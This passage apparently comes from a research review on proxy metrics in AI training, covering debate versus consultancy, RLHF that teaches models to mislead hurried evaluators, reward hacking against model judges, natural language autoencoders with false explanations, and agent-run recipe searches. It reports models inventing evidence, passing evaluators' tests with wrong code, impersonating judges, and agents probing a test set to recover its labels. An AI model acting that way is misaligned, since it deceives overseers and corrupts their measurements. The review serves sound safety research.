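The consultants' speeches also became less informative. In the final version, 98% of the material quoted in the second speech repeated quotations from the first. The trained consultant used 70% fewer quotations than the initial one, though this result was barely significant. The trained debater quoted 96% more words. When an untrained GPT-4o judged instead, the debaters' win rates correlated at 0.98 with those from the original judge. The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so some of what they learned seems to have worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

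### What an opponent contributes

If a confident tone makes any speech more convincing, a consultant benefits from it on every question, even when arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, both sides can use it, so neither gains an advantage. To win, a debater needs something its opponent can't match, and good evidence is usually easier to find for the right answer. An opponent can also point out false claims. This argument would fail if some tricks worked better for wrong answers than for right ones.

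Arnesen and colleagues ran controls that separate these effects. Trained consultants argued for each answer, and the researchers either averaged the judge's verdicts on the two sets of speeches or showed the judge both sets together.

| What the judge sees | Accuracy across checkpoints |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
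| A debate | 77% |

When the judge saw two consultants side by side, the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate shrank by seven points, even though these consultants had never faced an opponent in training and couldn't reply to each other. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from giving the judge both sides. One-sidedness also seems to have mattered in an earlier study with human judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors in that study's consultancies arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence.

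Refutation seems to have contributed little, since the judge was just as accurate when each side gave only one speech and neither debater could answer the other.

The evidence that an opponent improves what a model learns is less direct. Accuracy rose with training in debate, but it didn't rise as consultants became more persuasive, even when the judge saw two of them side by side. The debaters also used more quotations and succeeded with a different judge, which fits the idea that having an opponent improved their learning. However, when consultants trained to give only one speech, accuracy tended to rise with their skill, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. Some of the difference between debate and consultancy may therefore come from asking a consultant for a second speech when it has nothing new to answer.

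### Persuading people in a hurry

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at persuading people. In the question-answering task, the model answered two-option questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

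The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and sampled 250 questions for each task. They trained two question-answering models, one with a task-specific reward model based on human verdicts about similar arguments, and the other with a general one based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

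| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, people accepted 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but overall approval rose by only 6 points. If about half the answers were right both before and after training, accepting more wrong answers would alone have raised approval by 12 points, which suggests that people also accepted fewer correct answers. Their final error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than guessing.

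The evaluators' comments and tests help explain the change. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. After training, the programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

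Evaluators did not put less effort into judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes for both question-answering models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540. When the researchers instead trained models on actual correctness, correctness improved and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

### Objections to the time limit and the reward

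Most people need roughly a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, so in three minutes they can only skim it. The answer key came from people with no time limit, which suggests that careful readers could have caught many of the errors. The researchers took the three-minute limit from earlier studies and point out that anonymous users who rate chatbots may spend only about a minute on each judgement. The results are therefore relevant to hurried ratings, but the researchers didn't test whether the effect shrinks when people have more time.

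The reward design is a bigger problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that it never gave the question-answering reward models the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training received only the beginning of each story. In about 88% of the training examples, GPT-4o judged that this shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

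Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Next, they gave both the model and the reward model the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So most of the improvement came from access to the stories, while the newer model or the new prompts must have stopped the decline. They didn't rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the human evaluations.

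The original researchers replied that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also said that cut-off inputs are common in popular training software, and that they never instructed or trained the model to deceive anyone. But hurried people can still check a quotation or two, and the evaluators in this experiment had the story, while the reward model had none of it. The experiment is good evidence that training against a scorer that can't check facts can make a model better at misleading hurried people, but it is much weaker evidence about training on feedback from people who can check them.

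*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a product recommendation test, all four kinds of misleading language the study measured became more common after RLHF, including unverified claims and technically true statements that give a false impression.

### Training with stronger models

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the value of a debate opponent in a full reinforcement learning run. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution's final answer eight times, and the reward was the share of votes that called it correct. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy.

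Without an opponent, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to correctness. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions included commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques and earned a reward for every vote against the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the decline is more useful than the modestly higher peak to a developer who can't tell which checkpoint is best without an answer key. Part of this stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a learning rate a quarter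 as large and spent half of each batch on critiques.

The benefit also depended on restricting the critic. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The critic also learned to attack correct solutions, even when its prompt told it to confirm them, because only votes against a solution earned it a reward. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the players.

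They also discuss a concurrent experiment in which solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to persuade a weaker judge with spurious objections. The accuracy of the answers and the accuracy of the verdicts can therefore move in opposite directions, so a developer needs to decide which one to target.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this with best-of-n sampling in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). On programming problems, choosing the solution that a weak judge liked best raised approval but lowered accuracy. Showing the judge a critique of each solution raised accuracy, and selecting the most damaging critiques had no detectable further effect. Yet in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than no critic. A fixed critic may be enough for mild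 selection but not for longer training, which gives the solver time to learn what the critic misses. Arcadia's main selection experiments covered only 28 questions, so they could also have missed a small benefit from selecting critiques.

The advantage of debate over consultancy also varies among recent models without any training. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that the advantage appears only when the judge is capable enough. An earlier version of the paper reported gains of about 16, 14 and 14 points of macro-F1 for three of five pairings of debater and judge, and almost none for the other two. The gains depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

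These results support the difference Arnesen and colleagues found between training with and without an opponent, but only under certain conditions. The new experiments used maths, code and logic problems, where answers are easy to check. Nobody has shown that the same safeguards work on tasks where even experts disagree about the answer.

### What human judges add

A synthetic true score can show that a model has exploited its scorer, but not whether the same tricks would fool a person. Model judges can be a poor guide to this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about the claims, with no further training. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but barely changed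 with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%.

The total of 507 makes the human result look more reliable than it is. The percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. For a group that size, the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The group also started below 50%, so accuracy would have risen by about 9 points even if the debate had left everyone guessing at random. The consultancy percentages fit a group of 80, and the gap between the two groups' final scores is small enough to be due to chance.

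People can also report what happens after they act on a model's advice. *RLHS* (2025) had people shop with help from one of two models, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account. The buyers later decided whether to keep or return their purchases. The model trained on immediate ratings scored slightly higher on immediate satisfaction, so the later decision is worth measuring separately. Each shopping scenario had only ten people per model, so one buyer could change a scenario's return rate by 10 percentage points.

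The evaluations in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* have similar limits. The paper used about 100 questions per set-up to estimate how often people accepted wrong answers. Nine of the ten programming evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs, but the p-value was 0.049, so replacing one participant could have raised it above the usual threshold of 0.05. Chandna and colleagues corrected the reward in one of the set-ups but recruited no evaluators, so it is still unknown whether a model trained with that correction would mislead people.

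## A case study of explanations that reconstruct well but are often false

A language model represents the text it is processing as lists of numbers called activations. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Nobody knows the correct translation of an activation, so the researchers reward an explanation when a second model can use it to rebuild the original activation. The rebuilt activations become much more accurate during training, but the explanations continue to contain many false statements.

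### How an NLA learns

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that train together. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes an explanation of it. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and predicts the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the earlier layers. The model under study doesn't change during training.

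In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation. An explanation gets a higher reward when the reconstructor's prediction is closer to the original activation. The reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the same explanations.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − error / variance

The error is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The variance is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. A reconstructor that always predicted the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the error is 0.2 and the variance is 0.8, the FVE is 0.75.

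Untrained copies write nonsense when they receive an activation, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. The researchers then fine-tune the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these descriptions. Claude never sees the activations, so it is guessing, and most of what it writes describes the text. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

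The proxy here is reconstruction accuracy. The researchers want explanations that truthfully describe what the activation represents, but they can't measure that directly. They can check the explanations' claims about the text the model was reading, so they use the truth of those claims as a target metric.

The reward does not depend on whether an explanation is true. Because the reconstructor learns from the verbaliser's explanations, the two models can end up using false wording that still gives accurate reconstructions. For example, if the verbaliser writes "Paris" whenever a text is about Lyon, the reconstructor can learn to respond with an activation typical of texts about Lyon. The explanation will then earn a high reward despite naming the wrong city.

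### More informative, but no more truthful

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models. During training, they tested the explanations on five tasks where they knew what information the activation should contain. Performance improved for all three models, although some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions.

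They also had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the explanations against the text. It found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat through training. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places and other entities, and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, the explanation of a text about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of Korean royal annals, as a source, though the text didn't mention it. The writing quality of the explanations declined steadily during training.

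Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect fewer false claims as training went on. They found that deleting a single true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, though the results were noisy. But false claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. If a related false claim reduces the error even slightly, training rewards the verbaliser for keeping it, unless the verbaliser can replace it with a true one.

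### A decline in smaller models

Explanations became less truthful in a replication on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which used Anthropic's released code and 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for how true it was of the text. The researchers call a true claim "plausible" because it may still not describe what the model was computing. The average score fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning, while reconstruction improved to an FVE of 0.70.

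Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a similar pattern when they trained NLAs for three open models. The share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support rose with the FVE and ended between 78% and 84%. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, that share was between 76% and 93%. It was highest for Qwen2.5-7B, where only 7.4% of claims were supported. This is close to the replication's 7.6%, although the two groups graded claims by different rules.

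The explanations still became more useful in one way. Lek and colleagues paired each text with a similar one that differed in a relevant fact, such as who had lent a book to whom. A judge that saw only an explanation became better at telling which of the two texts it belonged to.

So the share of true claims was roughly flat for the Claude models and fell for the smaller ones. Model size could explain the difference, but so could the training method. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, an online post, points out that Anthropic trained the Claude NLAs with an unpublished reinforcement learning algorithm. The judges and grading rules also differed.

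### Training that starts from false descriptions

In one run of the Qwen2.5-7B replication, the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was added to every description Claude wrote for the warm start. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of 780 updates. The sentence took up part of each explanation's 150-token limit but, because it never changed, contained no information the reconstructor could use about a particular activation.

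In another run, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false. For instance, a description of a workshop on Latin American textile art placed the craft's origins in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

| Descriptions used for the warm start | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary guesses | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
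| Deliberately false statements | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The NLA that started from false descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well as the control, although 99.3% of what it wrote about the texts was implausible. Reinforcement learning quickly removed the useless sentence about Carthage but hardly reduced the false claims. The reward therefore seems to penalise text for being uninformative but not for being false.

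The false descriptions were still partly true, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, even when told to make everything up. The experiment also used one small model and a small training set.

### How a false explanation can rebuild an activation

The researchers offer two hypotheses. One is that a few true statements, especially about the last token, carry most of the information the reconstructor needs. The other is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode.

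There is good evidence that the end of the text matters most for reconstruction. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that removing an explanation's last paragraph, which normally describes the final token, made reconstruction far worse, while removing both of the others made little difference. The replication's researchers then trained an NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each of Claude's descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 updates, close to the control's 0.70.

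That result shows where the useful information is, but not that it comes from true statements. The last paragraph often quotes the final word correctly and then adds an invented quotation or a wrong prediction about what comes next. Grading the claims in that paragraph separately, or cutting the paragraph down to the quoted final word, would test the hypothesis more directly.

The evidence for the idea that the reconstructor decodes false statements comes mainly from editing explanations. An independent researcher trained an NLA for a larger model, Qwen 3.6-27B, and found that the text didn't support about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations. Replacing these with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the general topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. The researcher concluded that false details carried most of the information.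 But the replaced quotations may have included the correct last words, so a few true details could account for much of the drop. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) supports the idea more directly, with a case in which the reconstruction depended on wording whose stated content was false.

Both hypotheses may be right. Suppose an explanation contains two true claims that each add 0.05 to the FVE and 18 false ones that each add 0.02. Deleting a true claim would lower the FVE more than deleting a false one, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, but the false claims together would contribute 0.36 and the true ones only 0.10.

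### Describing the text without seeing the activation

A reconstructor can also do well from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a reconstructor only the last 12 tokens the model had read, with no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions. In another experiment, a language model that never saw the activation wrote a description based on the text. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation about as well from that description as from the verbaliser's.

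This baseline shows that an explanation can score highly by describing the text and leaving out anything else the model was computing. It doesn't prove that the verbaliser fails to use the activation. The verbaliser isn't given the text, so whatever it gets right about a particular text must come from the activation or a lucky guess.

The tests of informativeness have a similar weakness, because a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and use the tests mainly to compare NLAs with each other. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) had already found that a system could do well on earlier benchmarks of this kind without access to the internals of the model being studied.

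Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether an explanation is enough to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. A result in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates the difference. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that explanations identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations were still better at sorting them into categories, and Chalnev did not take the 95.7% as evidence that the descriptions were good.

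### Attempts to repair the reward

The researcher who trained the NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B added a fact-checking score to the reward. The score is the share of names, numbers and similar details in an explanation that also appear in the source text. If an explanation mentions Jake and 17, but only Jake appears in the text, the score is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, the average score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE hardly changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. A panel of language models preferred the explanations from the NLA trained with the new reward in 83.6% of comparisons.

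The researcher didn't report a control run that trained for another 800 steps without the new term. The term probably caused most of the rise in the score, since ordinary training hadn't made explanations more truthful in the other studies. The missing control matters more for the reconstruction result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the FVE keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so another 800 ordinary steps might have raised it further. If so, the fact-checking term left reconstruction worse than ordinary training would have.

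String matching is also a new proxy. An explanation that said Jake was 17 would get full marks if the text mentioned Jake and, elsewhere, a number 17 bus. A correct inference that used a name not in the text would lose marks. The verbaliser could also raise its score by copying names without saying how they are related, or by including fewer names. Even after the repair, more than half of the details did not match.

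Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as the fact-checker instead. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the explanations contained fewer false claims but became vague. For example, when a text was about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA attributed it to UC Berkeley and Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university.

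They got better results by training for 500 ordinary updates and adding the accuracy reward only for a final 50. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, vagueness increased only slightly, and most other tests showed no meaningful loss. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both supplied the accuracy reward and graded the final claims, so the verbaliser may partly have learned to make claims that this model accepts.

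Lek and colleagues avoided checking explanations against the source text because they think it would steer them away from information found only in the activation. Their method, Flow-NLA, instead changes the reconstructor's task. They point out that the ordinary reward depends only on the average of all the activations that fit an explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and an explanation correctly describes it as horizontal. Right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor still has no best guess. For activations of length 1, its expected squared error is 2 with or without the explanation, so the reward doesn't increase even though the explanation is true and useful.

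Flow-NLA adds random noise to the activation and rewards explanations that help the reconstructor remove it. If the noisy activation points between right and up, learning that the original was horizontal lets the reconstructor infer that it pointed right, so the same explanation now gets a reward.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary reward | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
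|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

For each model, the methods' average scores on three tests of usefulness differed by less than 1.5 points. Lek and colleagues trained and evaluated both versions over the same range of updates, a control that the string-matching experiment lacked. But most claims were still unsupported, and the theory doesn't explain why their share fell, since false wording that helps remove noise would also earn a reward.

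### The answer depends on the target metric

Whether an NLA's training counts as decoupled depends on what researchers compare with reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing measured several abilities over 500 updates, averaging 12 runs on Qwen3-8B. All the abilities improved in the first 100 updates, but their trends diverged after that.

| Target metric | Model | Change as reconstruction improved |
|---|---|---|
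| Five tests of informativeness | Claude models | Rose |
| Share of false claims about the text | Claude models | Stayed roughly flat |
| Writing quality | Claude models | Fell |
| Share of plausible claims | Qwen2.5-7B | Fell |
| Revealing a secret word, or a concept added to the activation | Qwen3-8B | Rose for most of training |
| Identifying a blogger's age group, or whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Qwen3-8B | Rose, then levelled off |
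| Identifying when a book was written, or the method behind a maths answer | Qwen3-8B | Rose, then fell |

No single checkpoint was best for every purpose. A developer who tracked only secret words would see no reason to stop training, even though an earlier checkpoint from the same run was better on the dates of books.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest different causes for the different curves. An ability may level off because the activation contains no more of the relevant information. It may decline, even though the information is there, because something else that could fill the same space helps reconstruction more. Abilities that are still improving may need more training.

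They suspect there is a ceiling on how well explanations can report the effect of misleading hints, since this requires knowing what the model would have done without the hint. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, found evidence that the activation contains more than the explanations reveal. Sood gave two open models survey questions with and without pressure towards a particular answer, then trained a classifier on the words in the NLA explanations. It was scored by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The classifier identified the model's answer almost perfectly (0.992) but did little better than chance at detecting whether the pressure had changed it (0.601 or below). On one set of questions, a classifier trained on the activations scored 0.765 at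 detecting this change, compared with 0.577 for one trained on the explanations.

Sood also added a sentence to each explanation stating whether the pressure had worked. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one. Sood interprets this to mean that training never rewarded the verbaliser for reporting this information. The reconstructor may also have been unable to use the sentence because the verbaliser it learned from rarely wrote any like it.

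### The case that the explanations are still useful

Anthropic's researchers read the explanations for themes rather than relying on individual claims. They give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which were more likely to be true in their data, and they look for independent confirmation.

This approach helped the researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations repeatedly referred to Russian well before the model replied, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. The explanations were useful even if many of their details were wrong, because the researchers needed only an idea they could check.

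Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for examining the model's activations. Anthropic describes the test as a toy model of misalignment.

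The verbaliser in this test started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its information about the supposed flaws could have come from its own parameters rather than from the activation. An auditor might not mind, because the information would still be about the right model. But this possibility makes the test weaker evidence that NLAs can read activations.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. It applied one unchanged verbaliser to three fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a different secret word, using the same text every time. The explanations still differed, so the differences must have come from the activations.

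Some evidence suggests that explanations can also reveal things a model can't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did well from the text alone, at least on books and native languages, which leaves less for an NLA to add. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which NLAs gave no advantage over reading the transcript when the task was to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

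## Reports from long development runs and a released product

Most of the researchers discussed so far set out to compare a proxy with a target metric. Developers have also reported gaps between the two in work with other aims, such as entering a competition or improving a product. These cases are closer to ordinary practice but have fewer controls. In most of them, AI agents repeatedly revise a training recipe or a set of tools and keep the versions that score well, so selection by score applies to whole recipes as well as individual answers.

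### A competition entry that outgrew its internal test

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which AI agents revised the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter language model. Post-training follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The researchers entered the results in a public competition run by the chip company NVIDIA, in which models solve logic puzzles by working out a hidden rule.

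In each round, eight agents started from the same code, which a person had checked. One agent kept the baseline recipe, to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent then studied the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round.

| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard | What the agents worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
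| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Nothing yet (starting recipe) |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Basic training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combining improvements and checking for noise |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Raising the internal score, especially on equations |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalancing the types of puzzle |

The two scores rose together until round 2. In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles and raised internal accuracy on them from about 0.65, where it had long been stuck, to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. Equation puzzles probably don't explain the whole gap. A 17-point gain on one type of puzzle can raise an overall score by 9 points only if that type makes up more than half of the test, so the internal score had probably risen on other puzzles too.

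The agents also tried giving equations less weight in training. Internal accuracy on equations fell, but the leaderboard score didn't. The instructions for round 4 therefore called for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the training data and choosing checkpoints by a reweighted score.

Shi and colleagues seem to give the agents too much credit when they present them as discovering that a measure had become misleading and changing what counted as evidence. The system's fixed rules already made the leaderboard authoritative. They also required the agents to track the gap between the leaderboard and internal scores, and to try a different kind of change if the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds. The agents still had to find out which changes failed to transfer.

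The leaderboard was also a proxy rather than an independent target metric, because the system fetched it every round and used it to decide what to try next. If eight equally good recipes had leaderboard scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of them would on average appear 0.014 better than it was. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* notes that repeated submissions could differ by a few points, so the final step from 0.85 to 0.86 could easily be chance. The competition's final ranking used a separate private leaderboard, where one team fell from second in the public ranking to sixth. Shi and colleagues give only the public score, which put them eighth of about 4,000 entries, one point behind the leader's 0.87.

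The gap in round 3 is much better evidence, since the internal score rose by nine points and the leaderboard score by one. Its cause is less clear. Both scores measure accuracy on puzzles, so the agents may have overfitted the internal test. The paper describes the internal feedback as coming from the same distribution as the objective, which would fit overfitting. But the remedies in round 4 are based on the assumption that the leaderboard has a different mix of puzzles.

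The shared starting code and the baseline agents made recipes easier to compare. However, the campaign ran only once, and no agents kept using the old instructions in round 4. Without that comparison, there is no way to tell whether the new instructions improved the leaderboard score.

### A detector that peaked early

*MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) had better controls. It studied a model that detects fake medical scans. The model's parameters stayed fixed while it improved the notes and image-analysis tools it used to judge scans. In each of 20 rounds, it classified 40 new images, compared its answers with the correct labels and proposed changes based on its mistakes. In a few configurations, a separate language model wrote the proposals.

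Each proposed change had to pass a two-stage acceptance test. The system first ran the current batch with and without the change, and rejected the change if it reduced the number of correct answers. It then made the same comparison on 100 other labelled images and allowed a loss of at most one correct answer. Neither stage used the four test sets on which Chen and Feng reported their results.

Across 18 configurations, accuracy on the main test set of 200 images averaged 3.0 points lower in the final round than in the best round. Four configurations beat the unchanged detector in earlier rounds but finished below it.

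Comparing the last round with the best of 20 exaggerates a decline. If accuracy fluctuated at random around a fixed level, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the best round would beat the last by about 3.0 points on average. Random peaks would fall in the first ten rounds about half the time, but 14 of the 18 configurations peaked there. Chen and Feng scored the unchanged detector in every round, and its score was never more than half a point above its final-round score. The early peaks therefore seem partly real. However, all 18 configurations learned from the same sequence of images, so a few especially useful early batches could have affected them all.

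Late in the runs, accuracy had mostly levelled off. The final score was on average within 0.2 points of the mean for the last five rounds. Chen and Feng think the system ran out of new kinds of mistake to learn from, and its proposals then became repetitive or added noise. In one early run, the system proposed the same note, about a missing part of the brain, in eight successive versions of its instructions.

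The system still improved the detector overall. The best configuration, which combined three separate reviews of each round's mistakes, scored 87.9% on 2,000 new images, compared with 76.5% for the unchanged detector. On the main test set, it peaked at 90.0% in round 6 and finished at 86.5%.

### Steady accuracy with different mistakes

In one configuration, the detector's errors shifted from mostly rejecting real images to mostly passing fakes, a change that overall accuracy did not show. The unchanged detector passed 60% of real images and caught 99% of fakes, for an accuracy of 79.5%. After 20 rounds, the detector in this configuration passed 94% of real images but caught only 72% of fakes, for an accuracy of 83.0%.

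The main test set contains 100 real and 100 fake images, so false alarms fell from 40 to 6 while missed fakes rose from 1 to 28. With equal numbers of real and fake images, the new version is worse if a missed fake is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. The accuracy curve showed no sign of a problem and peaked in round 18.

The reversal followed round 10, when the system accepted seven changes at once. Each had passed the acceptance test on its own, but the test counted correct answers without separating real images from fakes. It also allowed each change to lose one correct answer out of 100, so seven changes could together lose seven even if they didn't interact. Chen and Feng later added a check that rejects the whole batch if accuracy on either kind of image falls by more than 25 points. Accuracy on fakes fell by 27 points in total, so the new check would have caught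 the problem only if nearly all of the fall had happened in one round.

In one batch of Chen and Feng's runs, a programming mistake made the acceptance test score every proposal as a tie, so every proposal passed. One configuration finished at 69.5%, ten points below the unchanged detector. After they fixed the test, the same configuration reached 87.0%. They attribute the whole 17.5-point difference to the acceptance test.

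The true effect is probably smaller. The same configuration with a working test scored only 76.5% and 74.5% on two other sequences of images. Its average over three runs is 79.3%, about ten points above the run with the broken test. Even that gap is uncertain, because they report only one run with the broken test for this configuration. But the result suggests that a system that accepts all its own changes can end up worse than one that changes nothing.

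### Hidden tests for automatically discovered recipes

Researchers at Anthropic have run two larger experiments in which agents search for training recipes. In the earlier one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. A recipe's score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that it closed. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a recipe that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

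The agents reached 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences after a combined 800 hours of work. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. But the agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, which in effect turned it into a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored highest by luck, and used it to train the next. Some also recovered correct test labels by submitting both possible answers to a question and seeing which one raised the score.

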